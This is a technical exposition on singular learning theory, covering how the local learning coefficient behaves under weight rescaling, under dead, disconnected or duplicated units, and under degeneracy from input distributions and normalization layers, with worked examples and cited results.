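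Two networks that compute the same function can have weight vectors of very different lengths because of their training settings, and the length can change between checkpoints of a single run. Any measurement that depends on this length will vary for reasons unrelated to the learned algorithm.

### The precedent of sharpness

In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that networks generalize well at flat minima, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. Later researchers often measured flatness with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its largest eigenvalue gives the curvature in the sharpest direction.

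Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that rescaling a network's weights can change the curvature of the loss at a minimum without changing the function. For example, suppose one ReLU unit computes b·max(0, ax) with a > 0, the target is max(0, x), and the inputs are scaled so that the loss is (ab − 1)². Every point with ab = 1 fits the target exactly. The Hessian there has one zero eigenvalue, along the curve of solutions, and one equal to 2(a² + b²), which is 4 at a = b = 1 and about 200 at a = 10, b = 0.1.

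Dinh and colleagues proved that any minimum of a ReLU network with a nonzero Hessian has an equivalent minimum whose largest eigenvalue exceeds any chosen bound. In deep networks, many eigenvalues can grow at once. Measuring flatness by the volume of the surrounding low-loss region doesn't distinguish these minima, because that volume is infinite for every minimum with nonzero weight matrices. In the ReLU example the curvature can't fall below 4, but in layers that divide each weight vector by its own length, it can approach zero as well as infinity.

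Dinh and colleagues accepted that, among the minima ordinary training finds, flatter ones tend to generalize better. But they objected to explaining generalization by flatness without fixing a parameterization. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) adds examples from synthetic tasks in which both sharp and flat models generalize perfectly.

One remedy is to multiply the curvature by the squared size of the weights. In the ReLU example, the second derivative with respect to a is 2b², and multiplying it by a² gives 2 at every solution. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proposes one of several measures designed to be unchanged by rescaling. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, such corrections tend to be limited, for example to rescalings of whole layers.

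A small example shows why that limit matters. For two ReLU units with the loss (a1b1 − 1)² + (a2b2 − 1)², the squared length of (a1, a2) times the sum of the second derivatives with respect to a1 and a2 is 8 when all four weights are 1. Changing the first unit to a1 = 10, b1 = 0.1 raises this product to about 204 without changing the function.

### Why the exact λ doesn't depend on scale

The exact λ needs no correction for rescaling. Lau and colleagues proved that λ stays the same under any smooth change of coordinates that has a smooth inverse and preserves the loss. Such a change affects only the constant c in the volume law, as in the derivation of the g/2 reduction. Rescaling is one such change, so λ is the same at every point of an orbit.

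Rescaling does change the volume at a given tolerance ε. In a small disc of radius r around a solution of the single-unit example, the near-optimal points form a strip with an area of about 4r√ε/√(a² + b²). The area is 2.8r√ε at a = b = 1 and 0.4r√ε at a = 10. These areas differ by a factor of seven, but both are proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2 at both points. The infinite regions of Dinh and colleagues don't affect λ because the volume law applies only to points in a small ball.

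### Why a sampled estimate does

The standard sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), changes the weights at each step by

−(s/2)(nβ∇L_n(w) + γ(w − w0)) + noise.

Here s is the step size, γ is again the strength of the tether, and the noise has variance s in every weight. None of these settings adapts to the scale of the weights, but the curvature of the loss depends on it. Consider a direction in which the loss rises as Ku², where u is the distance from the minimum. It should add 1/2 to the estimate. With the tether, and infinitely small steps, it adds

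½ · 1/(1 + γ/(2nβK)),

which is too little when K is small. Without the tether, but with a finite step size, it adds

½ · 1/(1 − snβK/2),

which is too much when K is large. The sampler diverges once snβK reaches 2.

Multiplying normalized weights by α divides K by α². If we choose s so that snβK = 0.1, the direction's contribution to the estimate settles at 0.526, close to the correct value, within a few dozen steps. With the same s and weights ten times as long, snβK is 0.001, and after 200 steps the contribution has reached only a third of its final value. With weights a tenth as long, snβK is 10 and the sampler diverges. In the single ReLU unit, a step size that gives snβK = 0.1 at a = b = 1 causes divergence once a exceeds about 6.3.

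The tether matters at more extreme scales. With a million examples, β = 1/log n and γ = 1, a direction with K = 1 loses half its contribution when the weights grow by a factor of about 380. With γ = 100, the factor is 38. The noise also lengthens normalized weights during sampling, just as gradient steps do in training, and only the tether counteracts this growth.

Preconditioning, which gives each weight its own step size and a matching amount of noise, can reduce the problem. RMSProp divides each weight's step size by a running average of its gradient's magnitude. Van Laarhoven calculated that when RMSProp or the related method Adam trains a normalized layer, the effective learning rate is η/‖w‖ instead of η/‖w‖². The same scaling applies to a sampler, so making the weights ten times as long slows it by a factor of ten instead of a hundred. The tether's effect remains, because preconditioning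 in principle changes how quickly the sampler explores its target distribution but not the distribution itself.

### How large the errors are in practice

Lau and colleagues rescaled two adjacent layers of a small ReLU network by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, and their LLC estimate stayed constant up to statistical error. However, plain SGLD would have needed prohibitively small steps, so they used a preconditioner set by hand from the known factor. The experiment shows that a sampler can recover the invariance when given the right scale for each weight, but in an ordinary trained network it would have to estimate those scales.

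Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers on deep linear networks with known λ and about 100,000 to 100 million parameters. Each estimate used a million training examples and 50,000 steps, of which they kept the last 5,000. Every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size, but a significant fraction of plain SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. SGLD with RMSProp or Adam preconditioning was accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less between networks. It also ranked networks by λ more reliably, which matters most when researchers compare checkpoints. Its advantage was smaller at 100 million parameters than at 10 million.

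These results are for the most degenerate solutions. Hitchcock and Hoogland also tested less degenerate ones, in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters. At these solutions, the two preconditioned samplers consistently overestimated λ, while plain SGLD was accurate. SGLD underestimated λ at the most degenerate solutions of the same small networks. They have no explanation for the overestimates. An error that depends on how degenerate the solution is won't cancel when we subtract one estimate from another.

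The benchmark covers only mild rescaling. Hitchcock and Hoogland moved each solution along its symmetry orbit with random matrices that stretch any direction by a factor between 0.61 and 1.65, a range chosen to keep the calculations numerically stable. Their results therefore don't measure the error in a network whose layers differ in scale by a factor of ten or more.

There is little evidence from networks with LayerNorm. Lau and colleagues trained a two-layer, 3.4-million-parameter transformer with LayerNorm ten times and got very similar LLC estimates. All ten runs used the same weight decay and learning rate, so their weights probably had similar scales, and any error due to scale would have been similar too. A short forum post, *Minor interpretability exploration #4*, reports that the LLC of a toy model with LayerNorm "behaves as expected", rising sharply when the loss drops. Its author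 had no exact value to compare with and didn't rescale the weights.

The main theorem of *The Geometric Cost of Normalization* (Chun, 2026) is that LayerNorm's mean-centering lowers λ for the next matrix. Chun also conjectured that, for a matrix followed by LayerNorm, λ would fall by half the number of outputs if the inputs were positive numbers summing to 1 instead of Gaussian. Over five runs, the estimated λ instead rose by 0.92 ± 0.86. Chun attributes this to the estimator, which had given 2.26 where the proven value was 2.0 for a layer with a bias and no LayerNorm.

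However, the conjecture itself may be wrong. LayerNorm's output does not depend on the scale of its input, so inputs that sum to 1 constrain the matrix as much as all positive inputs do, and the true difference should be zero. The measured difference is about one error bar from zero, but its uncertainty of 0.86 is large compared with the expected effects of around 2.

Scale may also affect a published trend. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image network with batch normalization, at learning rates from 0.005 to 0.2, and found lower LLC estimates at higher learning rates. They used the same sampler settings throughout, with a step size of 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 3,000 steps, of which they kept the last tenth. At these settings, a direction with K = 1 contributes nearly its full amount to the estimate. If the weights are 3.2 times as long, K falls to 0.1 and the direction contributes only about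 40% of its full amount. Higher learning rates tend to lengthen normalized weights, so they could lower the estimate even if the function stayed the same.

The same researchers' experiments with weight decay are evidence that scale isn't the whole explanation. Stronger decay shrinks the weights. If scale were the main influence, this should have raised the estimates, but they fell. How much scale contributes to the learning-rate trend is still unknown.

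## Theorems on dead, disconnected and duplicated units

Built-in symmetries usually lower λ by the same amount at every solution of a given design, but idle units do not. A hidden unit is idle if it has no effect on the output or repeats what another unit does, and some of its weights are then free to vary. This degeneracy is parameter-dependent, meaning it exists only at settings where the unit is idle. It cancels in a comparison of two solutions only if both have the same number of units idle in the same way.

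### How a unit becomes redundant

A ReLU unit is dead if its input is negative for every example, so that it always outputs zero. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, gives the example max(0, −x1 − x2 − 1), where x1 and x2 are never negative. Since −x1 − x2 − 1 is at most −1, the unit stays dead under small changes to its weights, and its outgoing weight can take any value without changing the network's output.

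A unit is disconnected if its outgoing weights are zero. Its incoming weights then have no effect, whatever the activation function. If the incoming weights are zero instead, the unit outputs the same number for every input, so a bias in the next layer could replace it. Two units with equal incoming weights and equal biases have equal outputs, so only the sum of their outgoing weights matters.

Researchers studied these cases as obstacles to training long before anyone estimated an LLC. They use the term elimination singularity for parameter settings where a unit has no effect on the output, and overlap singularity for those where units coincide. According to *Skip Connections Eliminate Singularities* (2017), training can wander randomly along a set of solutions with overlapping units before it escapes, but in practice it more often slows down as it passes nearby. *Gradually Updated Neural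 Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2017) describes overlap as neurons collapsing into each other, which reduces the model's effective dimensionality.

The original definition of elimination required a unit's outgoing weights to be zero. *Micro-Batch Training with Batch-Channel Normalization and Weight Standardization* (2019) argues that this rarely happens in real networks. In a trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, even the channel with the smallest outgoing weights in a layer had weights that were on average 55% as large as the layer's mean. The paper therefore looks for ReLU units that always output zero.

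Unlike a dead unit, a ReLU unit whose input is positive for every example passes that input on unchanged, so it behaves linearly. If a layer has h such units, they have the same h² symmetry directions as two linear maps in a row, as long as the parameter changes are small enough to keep every unit active.

In the last mechanism, a bend moves without changing the network's function. The output of a ReLU network with one input consists of straight pieces that meet at bends, where some unit switches on or off. In a network with one hidden layer, a bend disappears if its unit's outgoing weight is zero, and it can then move anywhere. In deeper networks, a bend can be missing from the output even when its unit is in use. Suppose a unit in the first hidden layer computes h = max(0, x − t) and a unit in the second computes max(0, h − 1). The result is zero up to x = t + 1 and rises from there, with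 no bend at t. Raising t by 0.3 and lowering the second unit's threshold from 1 to 0.7 leaves the function the same. The hidden bend can keep moving until the threshold reaches zero, where it meets the visible one.

With an outgoing weight, this chain has five parameters. Rescaling makes two of them redundant and sliding a third, so λ is 1. With rescaling alone, it would be 3/2. Sliding is one of the hidden symmetries mentioned earlier. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) proved in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* that if no layer is narrower than the input, some parameter settings have no hidden symmetries. Such networks can therefore have this kind of degeneracy, but their architecture doesn't make it unavoidable.

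### One unit with ten inputs

We can compare these mechanisms using a ReLU unit with 10 inputs, a bias and one outgoing weight, for a total of 12 parameters. We assume that the network has an output bias and fits its target exactly under squared loss, and that the inputs fill a bounded region of ten-dimensional space.

If the unit is live, rescaling removes one parameter and the other 11 affect the function. Each of the 11 adds a squared term to the loss, so the unit adds at most 11/2 to λ. It adds less if the rest of the network can already make some of the same changes.

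If a unit's outgoing weight q is zero at the solution and the unit is otherwise normal, the loss near the solution is q² times a positive factor. Changing the incoming weights or the bias while q stays at zero does not change the loss. The unit adds 1/2 to the learning coefficient.

If the unit is dead with a margin, so that small changes can't revive it, the loss doesn't depend on any of the 12 parameters and the unit adds 0.

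Aoyagi's theorem for ReLU networks with one hidden layer agrees with these values. It removes every unit that stays at zero throughout a neighbourhood of the solution. It then divides the inputs into regions by which units are active, and applies the known formula for linear networks to each group of units. For a unit of this size, the formula gives 11/2 when the unit is live and 1/2 when its contribution is zero.

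Duplicated ReLU units need a separate calculation because the theorem holds the regions fixed, whereas the bends of two equal units can move apart. When two live units have equal incoming weights and biases, and positive outgoing weights, 11 numbers describe their combined output on the side where both are active, and each adds a squared term. Another 10 numbers describe how the two bends differ in position and angle. If the bends differ by a small amount δ, the function changes only in the strip between them. The strip's width and the change inside it are both proportional to δ, so the squared error is proportional to δ² × δ = δ³. The condition δ³ < ε means δ < ε^(1/3), so each of these 10 directions adds 1/3, and the duplicate adds 10/3, about 3.3.

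With a smooth activation such as tanh, there is no strip. When the incoming weights of the two units move in opposite directions, their first-order effects on the function cancel and a second-order change remains, so the loss grows as the fourth power of the displacement. This happens in 11 directions, each contributing 1/4 to the learning coefficient, so a duplicate adds 11/4.

An always-active unit contributes a linear function of the inputs plus a constant. The output bias already supplies the constant, so the unit adds 10/2 = 5 if nothing else in the network computes a linear function. A second always-active unit adds nothing, because the sum of two linear functions is still a linear function.

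The last column of the table counts the directions in which the loss has no curvature at the solution, which is how researchers usually count flat directions.

| State of the ReLU unit | Added to λ | Directions without curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Live, with its own bend | 11/2 | 1 |
| Always active, the only such unit | 5 | 2 |
| Equal incoming weights to a live unit's | 10/3 | 12 |
| Outgoing weight zero | 1/2 | 11 |
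| Always active, alongside another such unit | 0 | 12 |
| Dead with a margin | 0 | 12 |

A unit with zero incoming weights and a positive bias is always active. If it is the only such unit and its outgoing weight isn't zero, it adds 5 to λ even though it outputs a constant. Changing any of its incoming weights would make the output depend on the corresponding input, so they have to stay close to zero.

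The differences between idle units matter for Reading C, on which differences in λ track differences in algorithm. Suppose two networks compute the same function with the same live units, but one also has a dead unit and the other has a duplicate of a live unit. Their λ values differ by 10/3. With a million examples, a Bayesian learner would favor the network with the dead unit by a factor of about 10²⁰, ignoring constant factors, yet it would be hard to say that the two networks use different algorithms.

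### Spare units and the count of flat directions

Suppose a target requires 100 live units of this kind. A network with exactly 100 hidden units has 1,201 parameters, λ = 550.5 and 100 directions without curvature, one for each rescaling. Adding 100 dead units leaves λ at 550.5 and raises the number of directions without curvature to 1,300. Adding 100 disconnected units instead raises λ to 600.5 and the number of directions without curvature to 1,200.

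Doubling the width therefore raises λ by at most 9% in these two cases, while the count of flat directions grows twelvefold or more. Anyone who took that count as a measure of how simple the solution is would rate the wider network as far simpler, although it computes the same function with the same live units. Dividing λ by the number of parameters causes a similar error, because the ratio falls from 0.46 to 0.23 when the spare units are dead. Raw λ is much less sensitive to unused capacity. (Duplicates are the exception. A hundred of them, each copying a different live unit, would raise λ by 333.)

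If a large network has many idle units, they could account for most of the dense cluster of zero eigenvalues in its Hessian. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* attributes this cluster to rescaling and permutation symmetries. But permutations produce no zero eigenvalues by themselves, and rescaling produces only one for each ReLU unit, while a single idle unit in the example above produces 11 or 12.

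### Networks wider than their target

A real network usually has far more units than its task requires. For such networks, several theorems bound the lowest λ among all the parameter settings that fit the target.

Watanabe's general theory assumes a loss without corners, which ReLU networks violate. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, avoided the problem by bounding the Bayesian integral Z_n directly. They assumed that a smaller ReLU network generated the data. If the inputs are bounded or never negative, then

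λ ≤ half the number of parameters in the smaller network,

however wide or deep the trained network is.

The proof constructs a large set of good solutions. The weights that copy the smaller network must be accurate to within about 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. All other weights can range over a region of fixed size. Spare units in later layers have negative incoming weights and negative biases, so they are always dead because the ReLU outputs they receive are never negative. Extra layers pass the signal on through always-active units, and the output layer corrects for the changes they make. The volume of this set is proportional to n^(−k/2), where k is the number of parameters in the smaller network, and this gives the bound.

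The bound isn't exact because it doesn't account for rescaling. For the earlier ReLU network with 13 parameters, it gives 6.5, while the true value is 5. But it stays at 6.5 if we fit the same target with a network of a million units.

If inputs are unbounded, a large enough input might activate any spare unit in the first hidden layer. The proof therefore makes these units' outgoing weights small as well, which adds 1/2 to the bound on λ for each connection from a spare unit to a unit in the smaller network's next layer. With one hidden layer and one output, each spare unit adds 1/2, the same as a disconnected unit. This addition isn't always necessary. With Gaussian inputs, a unit with a bias of −1 and small incoming weights activates so rarely that the volume shrinks only as a power of log(1/ε), and the unit adds nothing to λ.

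Smooth activations don't allow dead units, because a tanh unit with nonzero incoming weights always responds a little. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, shows that spare units still add little to an upper bound on the local learning coefficient. In a network with one hidden layer, no biases and M outputs, each spare unit raises the bound by at most M/2, the increase from keeping its outgoing weights near zero, and often by much less.

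The case of one input and one output shows why. Let a1, a2, … be the outgoing weights of the spare tanh units and b1, b2, … their incoming weights, all close to zero. Together these units add

(Σ ai bi) x − ⅓ (Σ ai bi³) x³ + …

to the output. The loss is low when all of these coefficients are small. But the coefficient of x³ contains the cubes of small numbers, so it is tiny already, and the later ones are smaller still. Keeping them small hardly restricts the weights.

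Kurumadani turns this into a counting rule. The coefficients contain increasing powers of b, here 1, 3, 5 and so on. The rule counts coefficients from the lowest power up until the powers sum to the number of incoming weights of the spare units, and each coefficient counted adds 1/2 to λ. A hundred spare units have 100 incoming weights, which is the sum of the first ten odd numbers, so the rule counts ten coefficients and the spare units add 5 to λ. Each live unit in this network adds 1, so the hundred spare units, with 200 weights, add only as much as five live ones.

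Spare units can also duplicate a live unit, in which case the exponents in the rule are 2, 3, 4 and so on. A single spare unit then adds 1/4 to λ, compared with 1/2 if its weights are near zero. For up to nine spare tanh units, duplicating a live unit gives a lower or equal λ; beyond nine, keeping all the spare weights near zero gives a lower one. For one input, these values agree with Aoyagi's earlier exact results. With more inputs, the rule gives only an upper bound, which can be loose. For a linear network with 10 inputs, 10 hidden units, 10 outputs and a target of zero, the bound is 50, while the true value is 37.5.

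None of these theorems implies that training finds the most degenerate solution. Gradient descent may leave spare units live, for example because they fit noise in the training data or split a computation that one unit could perform. λ at such a solution can be well above the bound.

### Paths between equivalent solutions

Idle units also change how equivalent solutions are connected. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) studies tanh networks with one hidden layer. A network is reducible if one with fewer hidden units could compute the same function. Héctor Sussmann had earlier proved that this happens only if some unit has zero outgoing weights, some unit has zero incoming weights, or two units have incoming weights and biases that are equal or exactly opposite.

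When no unit is redundant, the parameter settings that compute the same function are isolated points. A network with three tanh units, for example, has 48 of them. Farrugia-Roberts proved that one redundant unit is enough to connect all the equivalent settings by paths along which the function never changes. If at least half of the units are redundant, a path of at most seven straight segments connects any two equivalent settings.

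The construction first changes a disconnected unit's incoming weights and bias until they equal those of a live unit. It then gradually shifts the outgoing weight from the live unit to this copy, so that the copy replaces the original unit, which is now disconnected. Repeating these steps can put the units in any order.

The LLC changes along such a path. With 10 inputs and tanh units, the redundant unit adds 1/2 to λ while it is disconnected. This contribution rises to 11/4 as soon as both units have nonzero outgoing weights, then returns to 1/2 when the transfer is complete. The exact λ therefore varies within a connected set of solutions that all compute the same function, whereas it is constant on the orbit of a built-in symmetry.

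Farrugia-Roberts notes that reducible settings have measure zero, so weights chosen at random would almost never be reducible. (For ReLU networks, this is true of settings with disconnected or duplicated units, but not of settings with dead units, which occupy regions of positive volume.) He argues that reducible settings are still worth studying because training doesn't choose weights at random and may favor solutions that need fewer units.

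A trained network also doesn't have to reach a reducible setting exactly. Suppose the outgoing weight of the ReLU unit with 10 inputs is 0.001 instead of zero. The unit is then live, and its exact contribution is 11/2. But with a million examples and a curvature factor of 1, the sampler described earlier typically varies an outgoing weight by about 0.003. This is larger than the difference between 0.001 and zero, so the estimate for this unit will be close to 1/2.

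### Idle units as a result of learning

Units may be idle because of the task, so the degeneracy they create may not be purely non-structural, even though the weights of a dead unit are free whatever the live units compute. Suppose we fit a network with four hidden units to data generated by a network with three. The wider network can fit the data with one unit to spare, and at such solutions its weights have freedom that they wouldn't have if the target required all four units. With 10 inputs and ReLU units, λ is 22.5 when the target needs four units, and it falls to 17 when the target is simpler and needs only three, with the fourth unit dead.

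This argument gives a reason why a Bayesian learner should prefer functions that small networks can compute. To explain why large networks generalize well, it also needs the assumption that small networks describe real data well. The theorems of Nagayasu and Watanabe support the first claim, because their bound depends on the size of the target network, not the size of the network that learns it.

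The argument also makes it harder to separate structural from non-structural degeneracy. The free weights of an idle unit contain no information about how the live units work, but the number of idle units shows how many units the learned algorithm doesn't need. If one solution uses three units and another uses four, the difference of 5.5 in λ reflects a difference between their algorithms, as Reading C predicts.

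But a ReLU unit can also die because of an unlucky initialization or one oversized gradient step, and in a wide network the remaining units can make up for the loss. Two training runs might then end with the same function but different numbers of dead units. Units that die by accident therefore add to the degeneracy that differs between solutions, which Murfet called the interesting kind on AXRP. We can't tell from λ alone whether a unit died by accident or the learned algorithm made it unnecessary.

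## Degeneracy caused by the input distribution

Even when a unit is fully in use, some of its weights can change without affecting the loss if its inputs never vary in some direction. In images of handwritten digits, for example, the corner pixels are usually blank in every image, so the weights that multiply them have no effect on the loss. This degeneracy comes from the data rather than the architecture, since the same weights would matter if some images had ink in the corners.

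### The span rule

Suppose a weight matrix W has d inputs and m outputs, and the third input, x3, always equals x1 + x2. If a row's first three weights are (a, b, c), those inputs contribute (a + c)x1 + (b + c)x2 to its output. Adding t to both a and b and subtracting t from c leaves this contribution unchanged. Each row has one free direction of this kind, so the matrix has m of them.

In general, let d_s be the dimension of the smallest subspace through the origin that contains all the inputs. We can add to each row any vector at right angles to this subspace, which gives m(d − d_s) free directions. To find λ, take a single linear layer with squared loss and a target W* that it can match exactly. Choose perpendicular axes along which the inputs are uncorrelated, write s_k for the mean square of the input along axis k, and write Δ_ik for the error of row i along that axis. The loss is

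L(W) = Σ_i Σ_k s_k Δ_ik²

Exactly d_s of the numbers s_k are positive, so the loss is a sum of m·d_s squares and

λ = m·d_s/2.

This is m(d − d_s)/2 below the value md/2 for inputs that span all d dimensions. Chun proves the rule in this form.

The rule depends on the span of the inputs, not on the dimension of the set they form. Points on a circle around the origin form a one-dimensional curve, but they span the plane, so they don't lower λ. Points on a straight line through the origin lower it by m/2.

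A bias acts like the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. With a bias, inputs confined to a lower-dimensional affine subspace therefore cause degeneracy even if that subspace doesn't pass through the origin. If the smallest affine subspace containing the inputs has dimension d_a, λ falls by m(d − d_a)/2.

The gradient for each row is a combination of input vectors, so plain gradient descent never changes the free part of the row, which keeps its random initial value. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel et al., 2024) points out that weight decay pushes this part towards zero. A network trained with weight decay therefore tends to ignore an input direction that first appears after training, whereas without weight decay its response depends on the initialization.

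### LayerNorm, RMSNorm and softmax

Earlier we counted the scale and shift directions that normalization creates in the matrix before it. LayerNorm also creates degeneracy in the matrix after it. It subtracts the mean, so its outputs sum to zero and span only d − 1 dimensions. Adding the same number to every weight in a row of the next matrix therefore has no effect, which lowers λ by m/2 for a matrix with m rows. RMSNorm's outputs lie on a sphere, which spans all d dimensions, so RMSNorm doesn't lower λ for the next matrix.

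The outputs of a softmax are positive and sum to 1, so they lie on a plane that does not pass through the origin. If they feed into a linear layer, adding c to every weight in one row of its weight matrix raises that row's output by c. When the layer has a bias, subtracting c from that row's bias cancels the change, so λ falls by m/2 for a layer with m rows, whereas λ stays the same if there is no bias.

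Attention layers with biases have the same degeneracy. The attention weights sum to 1, so the value bias only adds a constant to the output, and the output bias can compensate for any change in it. In the earlier layer with 768-dimensional embeddings and 12 heads of size 64, this leaves the loss unchanged along 768 directions and lowers λ by 384.

These effects are small relative to the size of the matrix. With m = 2,048 and d = 512, the matrix has 1,048,576 weights and a λ of at most 524,288. LayerNorm lowers this maximum by 1,024, or one part in 512, and the fraction is always 1/d.

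Chun's LayerNorm leaves out the learned gain and shift that most implementations include. The gain multiplies each coordinate separately, which tilts the plane without bending it. The shift can move the plane off the origin. The matrix then loses m/2 only if its layer has a bias, and the same condition applies to softmax. GPT-2 has such biases.

LayerNorm is part of the network, and the free directions it creates exist at every parameter setting and for every input. We therefore count them as a generic symmetry, although Chun attributes the reduction to the geometry of the data. Like other generic symmetries, they matter mainly when we compare architectures, such as a model with LayerNorm and one with RMSNorm.

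### Tests on a single layer

Chun tested these predictions on a linear layer preceded by LayerNorm, RMSNorm or no normalization. A teacher layer with random weights produced the targets for 2,000 Gaussian inputs, and Chun trained a student layer of the same design to match them until its loss fell below 10⁻⁴. Chun then estimated the student's λ with three SGLD chains of 8,000 steps each, discarding the first half of each chain, and reported the median of five runs.

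With 4 outputs, LayerNorm lowered the estimate by about 2.0 whether the layer had 6, 10, 14 or 18 inputs, as predicted. With 12 inputs and 2 to 8 outputs, the reduction was consistent with half the number of outputs. RMSNorm had almost no effect. The estimator failed for LayerNorm at 10 outputs, where the measured reductions clustered around 3 and around 7–8, with a median of 3.68 ± 2.07, while the theory gives 5. That layer has only 120 weights, so such small effects would be very hard to measure directly in a language model.

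Further experiments used 5 inputs and 4 outputs. In the first four rows of the table, the inputs lie on a curved or flat four-dimensional surface. In the last two, the input coordinates sum to 1, as softmax outputs do.

| Inputs | λ for unrestricted inputs | λ for these inputs | Reduction | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraboloid | 12.05 | 11.95 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Hyperboloid | 12.05 | 11.90 | 0.14 | 0 |
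| Saddle | 12.05 | 12.11 | −0.07 | 0 |
| Flat | 12.05 | 9.94 | 2.11 | 2 |
| Sum to 1, no bias | 10.38 | 10.62 | −0.24 | 0 |
| Sum to 1, with bias | 12.40 | 10.14 | 2.26 | 2 |

The reductions agree well with the theory. The absolute values in the first four rows fit a layer with a bias, for which the exact λ is 12 for unrestricted inputs and 10 for flat ones. Chun describes the layer as a weight matrix alone, which would give 10 and 8, but the predicted difference is 2 either way.

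For the inputs in the last two rows, Chun moved Gaussian points onto the plane instead of using real softmax outputs, to keep the variance high enough for reliable estimates. The same setup produced the doubtful LayerNorm result discussed earlier, in which the estimate moved in the opposite direction to the one Chun conjectured.

All of these experiments used a single linear layer. Chun conjectures that each normalized matrix in a deep network loses the same amount when all other weights are frozen, but hasn't tested this. Part of the claim needs no experiment. A change to W that leaves Wx the same for every input also leaves every later layer the same, so a network with p parameters has

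λ ≤ (p − m(d − d_s))/2.

The reduction is smaller if some of the directions are already free. If half of the 2,048 units in the earlier example are dead with a margin, their incoming weights have no effect with or without LayerNorm. LayerNorm then lowers λ by 512 instead of 1,024.

Chun also suggested that this reduction might encourage attention sinks, positions in a text that receive a large share of attention whatever they contain. A preliminary test on a small transformer found no significant difference between LayerNorm and RMSNorm.

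### Directions in which the inputs barely vary

The exact λ depends only on whether each s_k is zero, while an estimate also depends on how large s_k is. Chun studied this by adding a bump, A·exp(−α|x|²), to the flat surface at the origin. Any positive height A makes the inputs span the missing dimension, so the exact λ regains the full 2. With a wide bump (α = 0.1), the estimate rose gradually, regaining 0.04 at A = 0.1, 0.60 at A = 0.5, 1.32 at A = 1 and 1.77 at A = 2. With a narrow bump (α = 10), which few inputs came near, it regained only 0.33 at A = 2.

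We can explain these numbers with the earlier formula for a tethered direction, in which a direction with curvature K contributes

½ · K/(K + K0)

to the estimate, where K0 depends on the sampler's settings. Here K is proportional to the variance of the bump across the inputs, which is about 0.028A² for the wide bump and 0.0006A² for the narrow one. If we choose K0 to match the wide bump at A = 1, the formula gives 0.66 at A = 0.5 and 1.77 at A = 2, and 0.28 for the narrow bump at A = 2. All three are close to the measured values.

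Real data usually have weak directions. Yang, Mao and Chaudhari (2022), in *Does the Data Induce Capacity Control in Deep Learning?*, found that the values s_k for typical classification datasets drop sharply at first and then spread evenly over an exponentially large range. The span rule gives no reduction for such data, except for inputs that are exactly constant or redundant, even though the data hardly vary in most directions. The loss curvatures of networks trained on these datasets had a similar spread, but those of networks trained on inputs without this property did not.

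Yang and colleagues also proved an approximate version of the span rule for networks with many layers. The eigenvalues of a single layer's block of the Fisher information matrix are at most the mean squares of the layer's inputs along perpendicular axes, each repeated once per output, up to a constant that depends on the later weights. An axis with a small mean square therefore gives one direction with little curvature per output. In one network with about 0.8 million parameters, only about 2,500 eigenvalues of the Hessian exceeded a threshold based on the number of examples. The theorem gives only an upper bound, so it doesn't show that the data caused all of this flatness.

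To account for weak directions, Bushnaq and colleagues propose measuring λ at a chosen tolerance ε instead of taking the limit ε → 0. Their λ(ε) is the slope of log V(ε) against log ε. For the loss c²w² + w⁴ with a small c, it is close to 1/4 when ε is well above c⁴ and rises to 1/2 when ε is well below it. (They put the change near c^(1/4), but both terms equal c⁴ at w = c.) They describe the choice of ε as an open problem.

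For language models, weak directions include rare patterns in text. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, split the distribution of text into "modes", which are statistical patterns ordered by strength. They proved that, under certain conditions, removing the weakest modes from the data hardly changes an LLC estimate. The estimate then reflects a simplified distribution instead of the true one.

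One of their conditions is that the sampler's tether pulls harder than the loss in every direction. By the formula above, each direction then contributes less than half of its correct amount. With the settings they used for the language model Pythia-6.9B, the condition holds only if no eigenvalue of the Hessian exceeds 30. Chen and Murfet found no measurements of these eigenvalues for large transformers, and the figure they cite for a small image network is 150, so we don't know whether the theorem covers the estimates researchers make in practice.

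Weak directions also make the difference between RMSNorm and LayerNorm less clear. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) reports the angle between activations and the all-ones vector, the direction LayerNorm removes. In Llama-3-8B, a language model with RMSNorm, the angle after normalization averaged 90.15° with a spread of 0.15°. Random vectors in its 4,096 dimensions would have a spread of about 0.9°. The mean square of the activations along this direction is thus roughly a twentieth of the average over all directions. This doesn't lower the exact λ, but a sampled estimate could miss part of the direction's contribution.

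### Low-dimensional structure inside a network

The inputs to later matrices are the activations of earlier layers, so the span of those inputs depends on the weights as well as the data. Bushnaq and colleagues identify three structures inside a network that make its parameters degenerate. They count the free directions using a "behavioral loss", the squared difference between the outputs of the changed network and the original. They therefore don't count changes that alter the function but leave the average training loss the same.

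If a layer's activations are linearly dependent, the span rule applies to the next weight matrix. Suppose a layer of 512 units carries only three independent quantities, and the next matrix has 2,048 outputs. With all other weights frozen, the highest possible λ of that matrix falls from 524,288 to 3,072. Activations may become dependent because the network has reduced its input to the three quantities needed for its task. But each dead unit also creates a linear dependence, because its activation is always zero.

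The second structure concerns the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the network's output with respect to the inputs of a layer's units. If changing some combination of unit inputs has no first-order effect on the output for any example, the loss has no curvature when the incoming weights move in that combination. Each such combination gives one direction without curvature for every input to the layer. The loss can still rise at higher order along these directions, as it does for duplicated tanh units.

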